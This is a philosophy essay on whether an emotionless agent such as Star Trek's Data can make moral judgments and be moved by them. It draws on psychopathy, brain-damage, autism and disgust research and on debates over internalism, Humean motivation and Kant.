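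Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Neil Levy wrote that for them, stealing from people or hurting them is no more wrong than double-parking. *Psychopaths and blame* sets out a common explanation: psychopaths do not empathise with victims, so they do not see suffering as a reason against an act that an authority permits. If they thought hitting was wrong only because it broke a rule, they should say it is fine once a teacher permits it. But the psychopaths Blair studied tended to say that none of the acts they were asked about, including breaches of convention, would be acceptable, whoever permitted them. One hypothesis is that they were trying to show that they knew it was wrong to break rules, perhaps because they hoped to be released.

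In a second study by Blair and three colleagues, as Eggers points out, the psychopaths did rate moral transgressions as more serious than conventional ones, although they again failed to separate them by permissibility or authority. Eggers also thinks the usual inference from these studies, that psychopaths make no moral judgments, is self-defeating. When an ordinary offender says hitting someone is worse than interrupting him, he compares the two acts from a moral point of view, so his answer is itself a moral judgment. The psychopath answers the same question. Unless we assume beforehand that he makes no moral judgments, we should count his answer as one too, and then it can't be evidence that he makes none. This argument is convincing about seriousness but less convincing about authority, since someone could answer the question about the teacher just by thinking about how schools work.

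Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that the community regarded only half of the acts on a list as moral violations, and asked them to identify those acts. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) reports that the offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but that IQ and some components of the psychopathy score helped to predict it. One of those components measured emotional deficits such as a lack of guilt and empathy, which gives sentimentalists some support.

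The new test also has a weakness. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) objects that an offender who can select the acts that society rates as wrong may still not understand moral concepts properly. He might know what society thinks but have no opinion of his own. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards. If they have their own standards, they are not merely repeating what others say, although a questionnaire can't establish that those standards are moral ones.

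### Psychopaths on the footbridge

Researchers have also given psychopaths sacrificial dilemmas. In one, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it so that it kills one person instead. In another, you can stop the train only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man. If they reject pushing him because the thought of it horrifies them, psychopaths should be more willing to do it.

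The results conflict. Cima and two colleagues (2010) found that psychopaths, other delinquents and healthy people all judged such personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones. Andrea Glenn and colleagues found that psychopaths outside prison gave the usual verdicts, but with less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and emotional memory, and more in an area associated with abstract reasoning. This is the most encouraging result for Data, because these people seem to have reached the usual verdicts through a less emotional process. But reduced activity doesn't mean no activity, and brain scans are a crude way of detecting emotions. Other studies found psychopaths more willing to sacrifice one person for several. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites research on both sides and found that people with high levels of these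 traits differed in their choices but not in their judgments.

Part of the trouble may be that psychopathy has several components. *Rational, emotional, or both?* divided it into four facets and found that they were related to moral decisions in opposite directions, so a study's result could depend on which facets were prominent in its sample. The dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they measure a grasp of abstract principles, which someone can have without appreciating what is bad about distress. When its participants, who came from the general population, judged acts that cause emotional distress, those high in psychopathy judged them differently from the others. A person might therefore reason competently about the dilemmas and still see little wrong with frightening someone.

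Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. In a 2013 review, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong had concluded that if psychopaths have any deficits in moral judgment, they "seem subtle". These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that psychopaths make no moral judgments. Defenders of that claim have to say that psychopaths have learned to imitate other people's verdicts almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar dilemmas.

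Even the small deficits may not come from a lack of emotion. May notes that psychopaths are easily distracted, learn poorly from punishment and overestimate their own importance. A review of 20 studies also found that psychopaths and people with related disorders have trouble recognising sad and fearful faces. One psychopath broke into a house and beat an old man into submission, annoyed that he wouldn't stop screaming. He then lay down for a rest and woke to find the police there. A lack of pity may explain the beating, but it doesn't explain why he fell asleep at the scene. Data has none of these problems with attention and planning, so psychopaths are a poor model for him even if both lack guilt.

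### Brain damage and dementia

In 1848 an accident drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage. He reportedly became crass and had trouble keeping a job, although he seemed as intelligent as before. Historians dispute the details of his case. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues have studied better-documented patients with damage to the same region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients can describe their options and usually remember the social rules they learned, yet they make reckless and sometimes immoral choices. Damasio attributes these choices to a lack of "somatic markers", bodily signals that normally steer people away from bad options.

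Such a patient might know that it is wrong to spend his daughter's savings and spend them anyway. The failure would be in his decision rather than his moral judgment, and some evidence collected by Adina Roskies suggests that moral judgment stays relatively intact in people injured as adults. But it does change somewhat. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that patients with this damage were more willing than other people to say that one should sacrifice an innocent person in a direct, personal way to save several others. Mario Mendez and colleagues had found the same in 2005 in patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that often blunts emotion and leads to antisocial behaviour.

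Prinz cites the dementia study as evidence that people lose the capacity for moral judgment when they lose certain emotions. According to Eggers, Mendez and his colleagues say only that their patients judged differently. A patient who says that you should push the man because otherwise five people will die seems to have made a moral judgment. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, say the same, and nobody suggests that they have no moral opinions. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene even claims that these patients are right about the footbridge case.

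The brain-damage studies suggest that emotion helps most people to condemn this kind of killing, but how it does so is less clear. Damage to these areas may affect more than emotion. Blunted emotions may also make a patient pay less attention to the man on the footbridge, so that he reasons well from an incomplete view of the situation. Either way, a judge without emotion would not necessarily push the man. Data argues that sacrificing one life form for another is unjustified. If he applied this principle to the footbridge, it would lead him to refuse, as emotion seems to lead most people to do.

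The patients who worry Eggers most were injured in infancy. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people with early damage to the same part of the brain. Both stole and were violent, and when they considered social dilemmas, they thought only about what would happen to themselves. Someone who never considers anyone else's interests may well not be making moral judgments. But there were only two patients, and they also had trouble planning and reasoning about social situations. They had not learned the social rules that people injured as adults still know. Eggers remarks that one could just as well use these cases to argue that moral judgment needs certain cognitive abilities.

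### Autism and alexithymia

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett discussed autistic people who care about doing right, though they seemed to her to lack empathy as much as psychopaths do. By empathy she meant imagining one's way into another person's mind and catching some of that person's emotion. Autistic people, she argued, find this very difficult. Many feel cut off from others and have to work out by effort what most people pick up without trying. Yet some are conscientious, if sometimes clumsy, moral agents. Kennett's explanation is that once they realise that other people have needs and feelings, they can reason about how to treat them and develop rules for doing so. Psychopaths, in her view, lack the ability to see other people's interests as reasons.

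The autistic moral agent Kennett describes sounds a lot like Data, who has also learned about human feelings by study. Victoria McGeer offers a less flattering explanation. Autistic people can find the social world confusing and even painful, and rules make it more predictable, so they may want everyone to follow the rules without sharing the concerns that the rules serve. Someone could suspect the same of Data. But a person who only wanted predictability should care as much about the rule against pyjamas as about the rule against hitting, and the autistic children Blair tested in 1996 seemed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. McGeer's explanation may be true of some autistic people some of the time, but it does not explain that result.

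The bigger problem with using Kennett's argument to defend Data is that autism is not a lack of emotion. Autistic people seem to have ordinary emotions in most circumstances, and mainly have trouble with complex social ones. May notes that, on many accounts, they have difficulty understanding other people's emotions and concerns, not difficulty with compassion. An autistic woman may not notice that her friend has been crying, but be very upset when someone tells her. If she then comforts him, she may be acting from compassion. Kennett's argument is therefore a good objection to the view that moral agents must be able to catch other people's emotions, but it doesn't show that they don't need emotions of their own.

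Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, is more common among autistic people than among others, though many autistic people do not have it. A man with alexithymia might slam a door after a meeting and sincerely say that he isn't angry. He is no more emotionless than the woman who missed her friend's tears. His case does matter to one of Prinz's suggestions, which is that people who are asked for a moral verdict look inward and report how strong their feelings are. If the man cannot tell whether he is angry but is quite sure that a colleague cheated him, he did not reach that verdict by inspecting his anger. Prinz could still say that the anger was the judgment and that the man failed to recognise it as anger. (The same condition gives us some reason not to treat Data's own denials as final. When he tells Fajo that he does not feel pleasure, he may be right about the feeling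 and still be unaware of some functional emotion.)

### Adding disgust

Other experimenters have instead induced an emotion in people to see whether they make a moral judgment they would not otherwise have made. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a certain word. The participants then read stories, some of which contained the word, and rated how wrong the behaviour was from 0 to 100. They thought bribery was wrong with or without the disgust, but the average rating was 91.28 with it and 78.73 without. The disgust also led to more negative ratings of a story in which nobody had done anything objectionable.

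Prinz takes such results to support the view that an emotion can be enough for a moral judgment. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, considers what the participants would do if they found out about the hypnosis. Suppose a woman says that a blameless student is up to no good, and the experimenter tells her that she thinks so only because of a hypnotic suggestion. If she understands what it is to call conduct wrong, she will take her judgment back. If she doesn't take it back, we should doubt that she was ever using the concept competently. Jones concludes that genuine moral judgments have to be responsive to reasons, which a sudden feeling of disgust is not. This would count against simple sentimentalism, but not against the view that moral judgments are about which emotions an act merits. Data meets her requirement easily, since he gives up his opposition to Riker once the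 exocomps have a choice.

Prinz might answer that the hypnotic disgust was not a moral judgment because it did not come from a lasting sentiment about the student's conduct. That answer is reasonable, but then the experiment no longer shows that an emotion is sufficient for moral judgment.

In other experiments, participants sat at a dirty desk, smelled something foul, watched a revolting film clip or drank something bitter before they judged. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin collected 51 such experiments in 2015, with over 5,000 participants. The average effect of disgust was d = 0.11, meaning that disgusted participants' ratings were about a tenth of a standard deviation harsher. A randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust made no difference. The effect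 disappeared when Landy and Goodwin looked only at the unpublished experiments, which suggests that journals had been favouring positive results. Hutton's larger figure, a small to medium effect, is for smells and tastes alone. But the evidence about taste has since weakened too. In 2020 a group of laboratories led by Eric Ghelfi repeated an experiment with bitter drinks that Prinz had helped to design, and Eggers counts their attempt among the failed replications.

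Prinz and Angelika Seidel found somewhat broader effects when they played people irritating noise or uplifting music. Some average verdicts even changed from neutral to positive or negative. But May observes that these verdicts moved only from about the midpoint of the scale to slightly past it, and that irritating noise might distract people from the details of a story.

Nichols tested his theory that emotion turns a convention into a moral rule by asking people about a dinner guest who snorts and spits into his napkin. They rated this as a little more serious than other bad manners and a little less dependent on what the host allowed. Both differences were larger among people who were easily disgusted, but these people were no more likely to call the behaviour impermissible. Royzman and colleagues repeated the study with many more people, and measured their sensitivity to disgust two weeks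 earlier so that the questionnaire would not influence their answers. They did not reproduce Nichols's result, but found that some people condemned disgusting behaviour because they thought it harmed others, for example by leaving the rest of the table unable to eat.

### The siblings

Prinz relies on what Haidt calls moral dumbfounding to show that an emotion can be enough for a moral judgment without any supporting reason. Haidt and his colleagues told students about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who have sex once, using both a condom and birth control pills. Many students said it was wrong. When the interviewer rebutted their reasons one by one, some admitted they could not explain why it was wrong but insisted they knew it was.

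In one of the interviews, which Eggers has examined, the student says that a child might be deformed. The interviewer replies that with two forms of contraception there will be no child, and the student answers that the safest sex is abstinence. She may well think that even a tiny risk is too much for siblings, in which case she has a reason and the interviewer has refused to accept it. Other students may have stuck to their verdict because they felt tricked. Later studies, by Royzman and colleagues in 2015 and by Matthew Stanley and colleagues in 2019, suggest that true dumbfounding is rare.

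People can have reasons they cannot state. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, but few could state the rule. The unconscious inferences that May describes could produce moral judgments in the same way.

### May's rationalism and the sentimentalists' reply

May's positive case for the view that people infer moral verdicts from general principles rests on experiments in which psychologists change one detail of a story and see whether verdicts change. In one story, a woman puts a white powder in her colleague's coffee and he dies. People condemn her much more if she knew it was poison than if she thought it was sugar. They also think it is worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. They seem to think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, though a review by May and Adam Feltz found only a weak difference. Such details affect verdicts even in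 stories about damaged property, which are unlikely to upset anyone much. May thinks emotion helps mostly by drawing people's attention to the facts that matter.

Kauppinen complains that May's notion of inference is too broad, which seems right about at least some of the experiments. A verdict that depends on the woman's intention could come from reasoning or from anger, because people are also angrier with a poisoner than with someone who mistook the poison for sugar. To decide between them, we would need to know whether people become angry before or after they work out that she is to blame. The stories about property are better evidence for May, although a sentimentalist could explain those verdicts by people's disposition to be angry if the property were their own.

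Sentimentalists also reply that they are interested in responses to the act itself, so emotion unrelated to the act was never their main evidence. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* adds that a weak effect shows at most that emotion is not always sufficient for moral judgment, so it could still be necessary. Even if emotions only direct people's attention, perhaps nothing else would direct it to the right facts.

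This reply is fair, but sentimentalists who set the disgust experiments aside have to rely on the clinical studies, which are equivocal, and on philosophical argument. May explains why experimenters used irrelevant disgust. If somebody steals your wallet, you feel angry and also believe that he had no right to take it, so it is very hard to find out which of the two led you to condemn him. Disgust at a smell comes with no such belief, which is why Landy and Goodwin thought these experiments were arguably the best evidence available that emotion drives moral judgment. The experiments have mostly failed to provide the support that Prinz hoped for, though they have not refuted sentimentalism.

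### How closely the patients resemble Data

Nobody in these studies lacks emotion entirely. The burglar was annoyed, and the autistic woman was upset about her friend. If people with a little emotion can still make moral judgments, it might be because a little is enough. The studies also don't separate feelings from the functions of emotions. Damasio's patients have lost both the signals that used to guide their choices and the experience of having them. If Data lacked only feelings, he would still have functional emotions to guide him, so the patients' difficulties are little evidence that he couldn't make moral judgments. Their difficulties are relevant to a Data who lacks emotions altogether.

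Most of the patients with brain damage or dementia had normal emotions while they were learning right from wrong. They may still rely on what they learned from feeling guilt, just as someone who goes blind at fifty still knows what red looks like. Their intact judgments are therefore weak evidence about someone who never had emotions. The two people injured in infancy are a closer comparison in this respect, and so are psychopaths, whose condition develops early.

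May thinks emotions might be necessary for normal moral development without being necessary for adult moral judgment. A small child has to learn that hitting hurts before he can read, argue or follow a long explanation. He can't attend to everything, and distress at another child's crying directs him to what matters. Lacking such reactions at that age may affect everything he learns later. This explanation is speculative, but it implies that the need for emotion comes from the order in which human abilities develop. Data might not have needed distress to start learning about morality if he could already read, reason and remember whatever anyone told him. He would still need some way to pick out the facts that matter in a new situation.

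Prinz could rightly object that some verdicts are too strange to count as moral. A man who condemned acts only when they took place on a Tuesday would not be making moral judgments. The moral/conventional task was supposed to distinguish moral judgments from others, but it does not do so reliably. Patients who would push one man to save five are still clearly making moral judgments, because they take the lives of strangers into account. The two people injured in infancy may not be, since they considered only themselves. Data does consider others, since he offers to die in the exocomps' place.

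## Whether an agent without feelings can be moved by its judgments

A man who thinks it wrong to spend his daughter's savings usually has some reluctance to do it, even if he does it anyway. If he had no reluctance at all, motivational internalists would deny that he thought it wrong. If they are right, Data can judge it wrong to sacrifice the exocomps only if that judgment gives him some motive to lock the transporter.

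### The argument from internalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the best-known argument that moral judgments are not just beliefs:

1. Whoever makes a moral judgment has at least some motivation to act on it.
2. Beliefs alone never motivate anyone.
3. Therefore, a moral judgment consists, at least partly, of some state other than belief.

Blackburn and Gibbard defend internalism by pointing out that moral thought could have helped our ancestors only if it affected what they did. People who agreed that stealing was wrong and went on stealing would have gained nothing by agreeing. The claim that beliefs cannot motivate without desires is the Humean theory of motivation. Philosophers usually explain it by how beliefs and desires respond to facts. Suppose Data believes that the transporter is locked, and a test shows that it is open. He should give up the belief. But if he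 wants the transporter locked, the test gives him no reason to stop wanting that, and he will lock it.

If the argument works, it shows only that a moral judge needs a state that moves him, which could be a desire or a plan. The owner of the stolen bicycle, for example, was calm when she filled in the police form. Emotion would be necessary only if desire required it, and the philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that it does. He suggests that a mind with only beliefs and desires is possible, using the example of Spock, the officer in the original *Star Trek* who thinks people would be better off without emotions. Emotion gives people a sense of urgency, but perhaps desire could do that by itself, since Spock acts promptly when he has to. Spock is fictional, like Data, so he only illustrates the possibility. McGinn's other example, the shark, would be better evidence if we knew what sharks feel.

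The argument therefore allows Data to make moral judgments without feelings or emotions, as long as he has desires. If he has no desires, it implies that he can't make them. Anyone who thinks he could still judge the plan wrong has to deny either that moral judgments always motivate or that beliefs never do.

### People who judge and do not care

Externalists deny that moral judgments always motivate. Their main example is the amoralist, who knows that an act is wrong and does not care. A landlord, for instance, might evict a sick tenant in January while agreeing that it is wrong and being able to explain why, yet have no inclination to let her stay. He isn't weak-willed, because a weak-willed landlord would have been somewhat reluctant to evict her.

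Internalists reply that the landlord doesn't really judge the eviction wrong. Swan (2004), in *Moral Judgment and Emotions*, reports Michael Smith's suggestion that such a person uses "wrong" only in inverted commas, to repeat other people's verdict. This is plausible for some amoralists, but not for one who disagrees with everybody around him. Suppose the whole town approves of evicting anyone who falls behind with the rent, and the landlord alone concludes that evicting his tenant is wrong because she could not have foreseen her illness. He can't be repeating the town's verdict. Similarly, a Data without desires could reason from his own case to that of the exocomps before anyone else on the Enterprise had formed a view.

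Swan mainly argues against Linda Zagzebski, who thinks we cannot see a father's neglect of his child *as* contemptible without feeling contempt, although we can see *that* it is contemptible without feeling anything. On her view, only judgments that express the feeling are motivating in themselves, and the verdict that something is wrong is even further from the feeling. She still counts unfelt verdicts as moral judgments, so Data could make them. Swan objects that Zagzebski has the order backwards, because children of about three can already tell moral rules from conventional ones but probably don't understand contempt.

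Swan also argues that people can express attitudes they don't have. "I'm sorry" expresses regret even when a bored clerk says it, and by a similar convention "that's wrong" expresses disapproval. On his account, someone who says "that's wrong" also asserts that a justified moral standard forbids the act, and can do so without any motivation to comply. If Swan is right, Data's moral sentences could express disapproval even if he had no desires, but we couldn't tell from them whether he disapproved.

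Externalists must explain why people who judge an act wrong are so regularly motivated not to do it. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) argues that the judgment and the motivation have a common cause in a person's emotional disposition. For example, a woman's disposition makes her feel guilty at the thought of lying to a friend, and the guilt leads her to believe that lying is wrong. The same disposition includes an aversion to lying, which keeps her honest. Her belief can also motivate her if she has a general desire not to do wrong. Without emotions, Data would lack the common cause. He would have to rely on the general desire, or on particular ones such as wanting the exocomps to survive, so he could more easily than a human judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

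According to externalism, a version of Data without desires could make moral judgments, but he could never act on them if the Humean theory is true of him. He would be much stranger than the landlord, who wants his rent. He might not even tell anyone his verdict, since telling someone is an action. Danielle Bromwich argues that a belief alone can motivate a person to answer a question. Sinhababu replies that people dislike being unhelpful or saying something false, which suggests that a desire motivates them. If he is right, this version of Data would need a mechanism like that of the ship's computer to answer questions, one that produces an answer whenever somebody asks.

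### Beliefs that produce desires

Michael Smith thinks that a moral belief can give a rational person a new desire. On his view, an agent is more coherent if she is motivated to do what she believes her ideally rational and informed adviser would want her to do. Suppose Data has no desires but concludes that such an adviser would want him to protect the exocomps. If he is rational, he will come to want to protect them. If he remains unmoved, Smith can say that he has made the judgment but is irrational.

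Richard Joyce raises a difficulty for theories on which moral judgments are beliefs about how some ideal person would react. Someone might care no more about that reaction than about whether drunken Vikings would mock what he is about to do. Smith answers that ignoring your own ideally rational adviser is incoherent in a way that ignoring Vikings is not. This is persuasive for people who already have aims and want good advice about them. It is harder to say what an adviser would want for a being that wants nothing. Smith expects fully rational agents to converge on the same desires wherever they start, but Humeans doubt that reason can do this.

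Sinhababu accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians" because Smith allows reasoning to create desires that do not come from earlier ones. That is mostly a complaint about who deserves to be called a Humean. He makes a better argument in discussing an example from Stephen Darwall, in which Roberta learns that other people are suffering, is shocked and dismayed, and forms a desire to help them, apparently from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence that she was already averse to suffering, since people are not usually dismayed by news about things they don't care about.

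This explains Roberta well, but it may not apply to an android. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Sinhababu defends the theory only for human beings. He doesn't think it is a necessary truth, and allows that non-human agents with a different psychology may be possible. So even if he is right that beliefs alone never move people, Data's beliefs alone might move him.

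John McDowell thinks beliefs can move people too. A kind woman may see that her friend is lonely and recognise this as a reason to visit him. On McDowell's view, her recognition explains the visit, and no separate desire has to help cause it. We can still say she wanted to go, but only because the reason moved her. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, objects that moral reasons stand out to virtuous people as food stands out to the hungry, which suggests that a desire is directing their attention.

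Even if McDowell is right, his view does little to show that Data could be moved by his judgments without having desires. If the danger to the exocomps left Data unmoved, he would not see it as a virtuous person does. If it did move him, we could say that he wanted to protect them.

### Whether a desire has to be felt

So far we have assumed that Data can have desires without feeling anything. This is true by definition if a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, as Semler holds. But Sinhababu thinks human desires also cause pleasure when their objects become more likely and displeasure when they become less likely. They direct a person's attention to things she associates with those objects, and their effects grow stronger when she perceives or imagines the objects vividly. A traveller who wants to catch her flight keeps looking at the clock, feels anxious in heavy traffic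 and is relieved to find the gate still open.

If every desire had to cause felt pleasure and displeasure, a Data without feelings would have no desires, and the argument from internalism would exclude him as well. This is probably the best argument from internalism to a need for feelings. But Sinhababu's account describes human desires, and one of his examples shows that motivation and feeling can occur separately. His aversion to being naked in public makes him uncomfortable when he vividly imagines it, though he has nothing to do about it. When he dresses in the morning, the same aversion motivates him without making him feel anything.

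The review of *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the opposite case, in which pleasure occurs without motivation. Some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even if bribed and guaranteed that nobody would find out. If so, pleasure is a poor test of whether someone has the desire. Sinhababu could answer that the daydreamers do have a desire but that stronger ones oppose it. Even so, a desire that usually causes pleasure may still have its other effects in a being that cannot feel pleasure, just as aspirin still thins the blood of someone who cannot feel pain.

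One of Sinhababu's claims does count against Data. He says that when behaviour lacks the usual connection with pleasure and displeasure, as in some cases of pure compulsion, the action is not the person's own. If this applied to androids, everything Data did would be like compulsive hand-washing. But the washing seems alien to a person partly because she goes on after she knows her hands are clean, whereas Data stops blocking the transporter when he no longer needs to.

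The effect of desire on attention is more helpful to Data. If he wants nobody to come to harm, this desire could draw his attention to signs of harm without any sympathy or unease. This partly explains how a mind without emotions could notice morally important facts, but desire directs attention only to things the agent already associates with what it wants. Data still had to connect an exocomp's shutting down with the possibility that it was protecting itself.

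Hume illustrates the effect of vividness with a story about Athens. Themistocles told only Aristides of his plan to burn the other Greeks' ships. Aristides reported that the plan would be very advantageous and very unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. Hume doubts that this shows a great love of justice, because the citizens had heard the benefit described only as "advantageous" and might have voted differently if they had pictured the burning ships and their own command of the sea. An android whose desires did not grow with vividness would be harder to tempt with such a picture.

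### An order and a burning deck

Sinhababu's rule for motivation, which Koh quotes, lets us work through a decision in numbers. A desire motivates someone to act in proportion to its strength multiplied by how much she thinks the action would raise the probability of getting what she wants. If she thinks the action would lower that probability, the desire motivates her not to do it. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu (2011) adds up these motivations for each action, and the agent does whatever has the highest total.

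Suppose a captain orders Data to seal a burning deck immediately, while two crew members are still inside. Data thinks they have a 20 per cent chance of surviving if he obeys and a 70 per cent chance if he refuses and keeps the door open for two more minutes. Waiting lowers the ship's chance of surviving from 99 to 98 per cent. All the numbers, including the strengths of his desires, are invented.

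| What Data wants | Strength | Change in probability if he refuses | Motivation to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two crew members survive | 60 | +0.50 | +30 |
| He carries out the captain's order | 20 | −1.00 | −20 |
| The ship survives | 400 | −0.01 | −4 |
| Total | | | +6 |

Refusing scores 6 points higher than obeying, so Data keeps the door open. If he concludes from a new scan that waiting would raise the crew members' chance of survival by only 30 percentage points, their survival contributes 60 × 0.30 = 18. The total is then 18 − 20 − 4 = −6, and he seals the deck. He cares about them as much as before, but thinks waiting would help them less.

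A human officer with the same desires and the new scan might see the crew members' photographs on her screen. The photographs are no evidence of whether the crew members are alive, but seeing them might raise the force of her desire to save them from 60 to 90. That desire would then contribute 27, the total would be +3, and she would refuse. Sinhababu would call this irrational, because he measures rationality by the lasting strength of desires and not by their force at the moment of decision. A sentimentalist could reply that she appreciated what was at stake only when she saw their faces. The arithmetic can't settle which of them is right, because the 60 is one of its inputs.

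The calculation so far leaves out moral judgment. Suppose that, after the new scan, Data still thinks it is very probably wrong to seal the deck, and that refusing would raise his chance of avoiding wrongdoing from 10 to 90 per cent. If he also wants not to do wrong, with a strength of 10, this contributes 10 × 0.80 = 8. The total rises from −6 to +2, and he refuses. An amoralist could agree with Data about what is wrong, but his desire not to do wrong would have a strength of zero, so his moral belief would contribute 0 × 0.80 = 0. If Data has no desires, every strength is zero, and no change in his beliefs can alter the total.

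### Véliz on feeling the pull of reasons

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that an agent can change what it does in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them. She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and doesn't know what it feels like when your arms hurt. In a harder case, a woman asks a philosophical zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain.

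If Data were standing on a woman's foot and she told him why he should move, he might step back because she wants the pain to stop and he wants her not to be in a state she wants to end. His reason would be close to the one she gave, even if he does not know what pain is like.

Véliz calls her view Humean, because Hume held that beliefs need the help of passions to move anyone. But Hume's view supports her conclusion only if every passion has to be felt in the way she means. Hume thought that some passions are calm, that we know these more by their effects than by how they feel, and that they can defeat violent ones. Véliz also quotes David Shoemaker's claim that, without emotional investment, all of an agent's options would be on an equal footing. This would be true of Data if he had no desires, but the desires in the table give him a clear preference between keeping the door open and sealing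 it, whether or not he feels anything.

Semler replies that moral motivation would obviously need feelings if people did everything for their own pleasure. Most philosophers deny that people do this, because people sometimes help others for the others' sake, or because it is right. This doesn't fully answer Véliz, because feeling can be part of a person's motive even when pleasure isn't her aim. A nurse, for example, can sit with a dying patient entirely for his sake and still be moved by what she feels for him.

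Semler's better argument is that a being without consciousness can still want other people to do well. She adds that it might have more desires for others' good than for its own, since it wouldn't enjoy getting what it wanted. That is possible, but it wouldn't enjoy helping anyone either, so its desires would depend on how its makers designed it or how it learned. Semler accepts that something would have to replace the motivation that feelings provide in humans.

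Véliz would answer that such goals do not really belong to the agent. In her words, "entities that do not feel cannot value". She points out that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a killer robot cannot think about what it does and become a pacifist. These would be serious objections to a machine that could only pursue the goal its programmers gave it, but Riker can persuade Data, at least on screen. If Data's offer to die in the exocomps' place isn't a sign that he values their lives, Véliz needs to explain what feeling would add besides the feeling itself.

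### Kant on duty and respect

The burning deck also raises a worry for the view that desires are enough. *Reflective Efficacy*, a reply to Sinhababu's book, imagines Al, who is tempted to use all of a spaceship's energy but also wants to follow the rule that everyone gets an equal share. If his mind contains only desires, the stronger one wins, and the theory cannot distinguish a desire's strength from the authority it ought to have. Similarly, if Data's desire to obey had a strength of 30 instead of 20, he would have sealed the deck even before the new scan. Sinhababu can say that this would have been wrong, because he treats moral judgments as beliefs about objective facts. But on his theory, Data's belief that it was wrong could influence him only through some desire.

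Immanuel Kant thought that reason could move people directly. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, as duty requires, but does so because it is good for business. Kant then imagines a philanthropist whose grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, and who now helps someone in need only because he ought to. Kant thinks this act has moral worth that the man's earlier, warm-hearted help lacked, and he says the same of a naturally cold man who helps from duty. If Data wants to keep the exocomps alive, Kant would ask whether he would still protect them if he had no such desire and only recognised that he ought to.

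Kant thought that people who act from duty recognise the moral law and feel respect for it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he describes this feeling as partly painful, because the law humbles our self-conceit, and partly uplifting, because the law comes from our own reason. Unlike fear or affection, respect comes from reason itself. Kant's interpreters disagree about whether this feeling is what moves us, or whether recognising the law moves us and the feeling is only an effect of that recognition. On the first reading, a Data without feelings lacks the motive that Kant admired in humans, but on the second he could act from duty without feeling respect.

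Two passages suggest that Kant would have found Data hard to classify. In the *Critique*, he says that we cannot attribute respect to God or to any being without sensibility, because nothing in such a being resists the moral law. So not every good will needs to feel respect. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he writes that a human with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. Without feelings, Data feels no respect, like God, but he also has desires that can conflict with his duty, as humans do, such as his desire to obey a captain. He would need something to restrain those desires, as respect does in humans, and perhaps an unfelt state could do it.

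Sinhababu thinks that what Kant called duty is a kind of desire. Someone who takes promises seriously becomes anxious when it looks like she will have to break one, keeps thinking about the person she made it to, and is relieved if she finds a way out. People behave this way when they are averse to something, so he thinks the simplest explanation is that she is averse to breaking promises. A belief about duty that had all these effects would duplicate what desire already does.

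This is a strong argument about people who feel that way. But Sinhababu grants that we would have reason to reject his theory if the experiences it predicts were absent. A Data without feelings would keep his promises without anxiety or relief, so we would have less evidence that a desire was moving him rather than a belief about his duty. We could still observe whether he kept returning to the promise while busy with something else, and whether he looked for ways to keep it before anyone reminded him.

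## Keeping a moral commitment without emotion

People often struggle to keep promises they made easily. When Data judges it wrong to sacrifice the exocomps and locks the transporter, he acts on his judgment once. His crewmates also need to know whether he would do so next week if someone more persuasive than Riker gave the order, or if he badly wanted something he could get only through the exocomps' deaths.

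### What makes a commitment stable

A commitment is stable if the agent keeps it under temptation and pressure but changes it when there is good reason to. A time lock on a bank vault keeps robbers out, but it also stays shut when a cashier is still inside. A fixed rule in a computer program likewise resists pressure but stays the same whatever the reasons for changing it. A passing verdict gives way to temptation. On Monday a father decides that it would be wrong to read his daughter's diary. On Tuesday, alone in the house and curious, he decides, perhaps just as sincerely, that parents have a right to know.

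It is hard to keep a commitment while staying open to good reasons to change it, because people who are tempted tend to find reasons to give in. The father's argument on Tuesday may sound better to him than Monday's did. He needs some way to tell it from an argument that ought to change his mind, such as one based on evidence that his daughter is in danger. Data seems to manage this, since he holds firm when threatened with a court martial but relents when the exocomps are given a choice.

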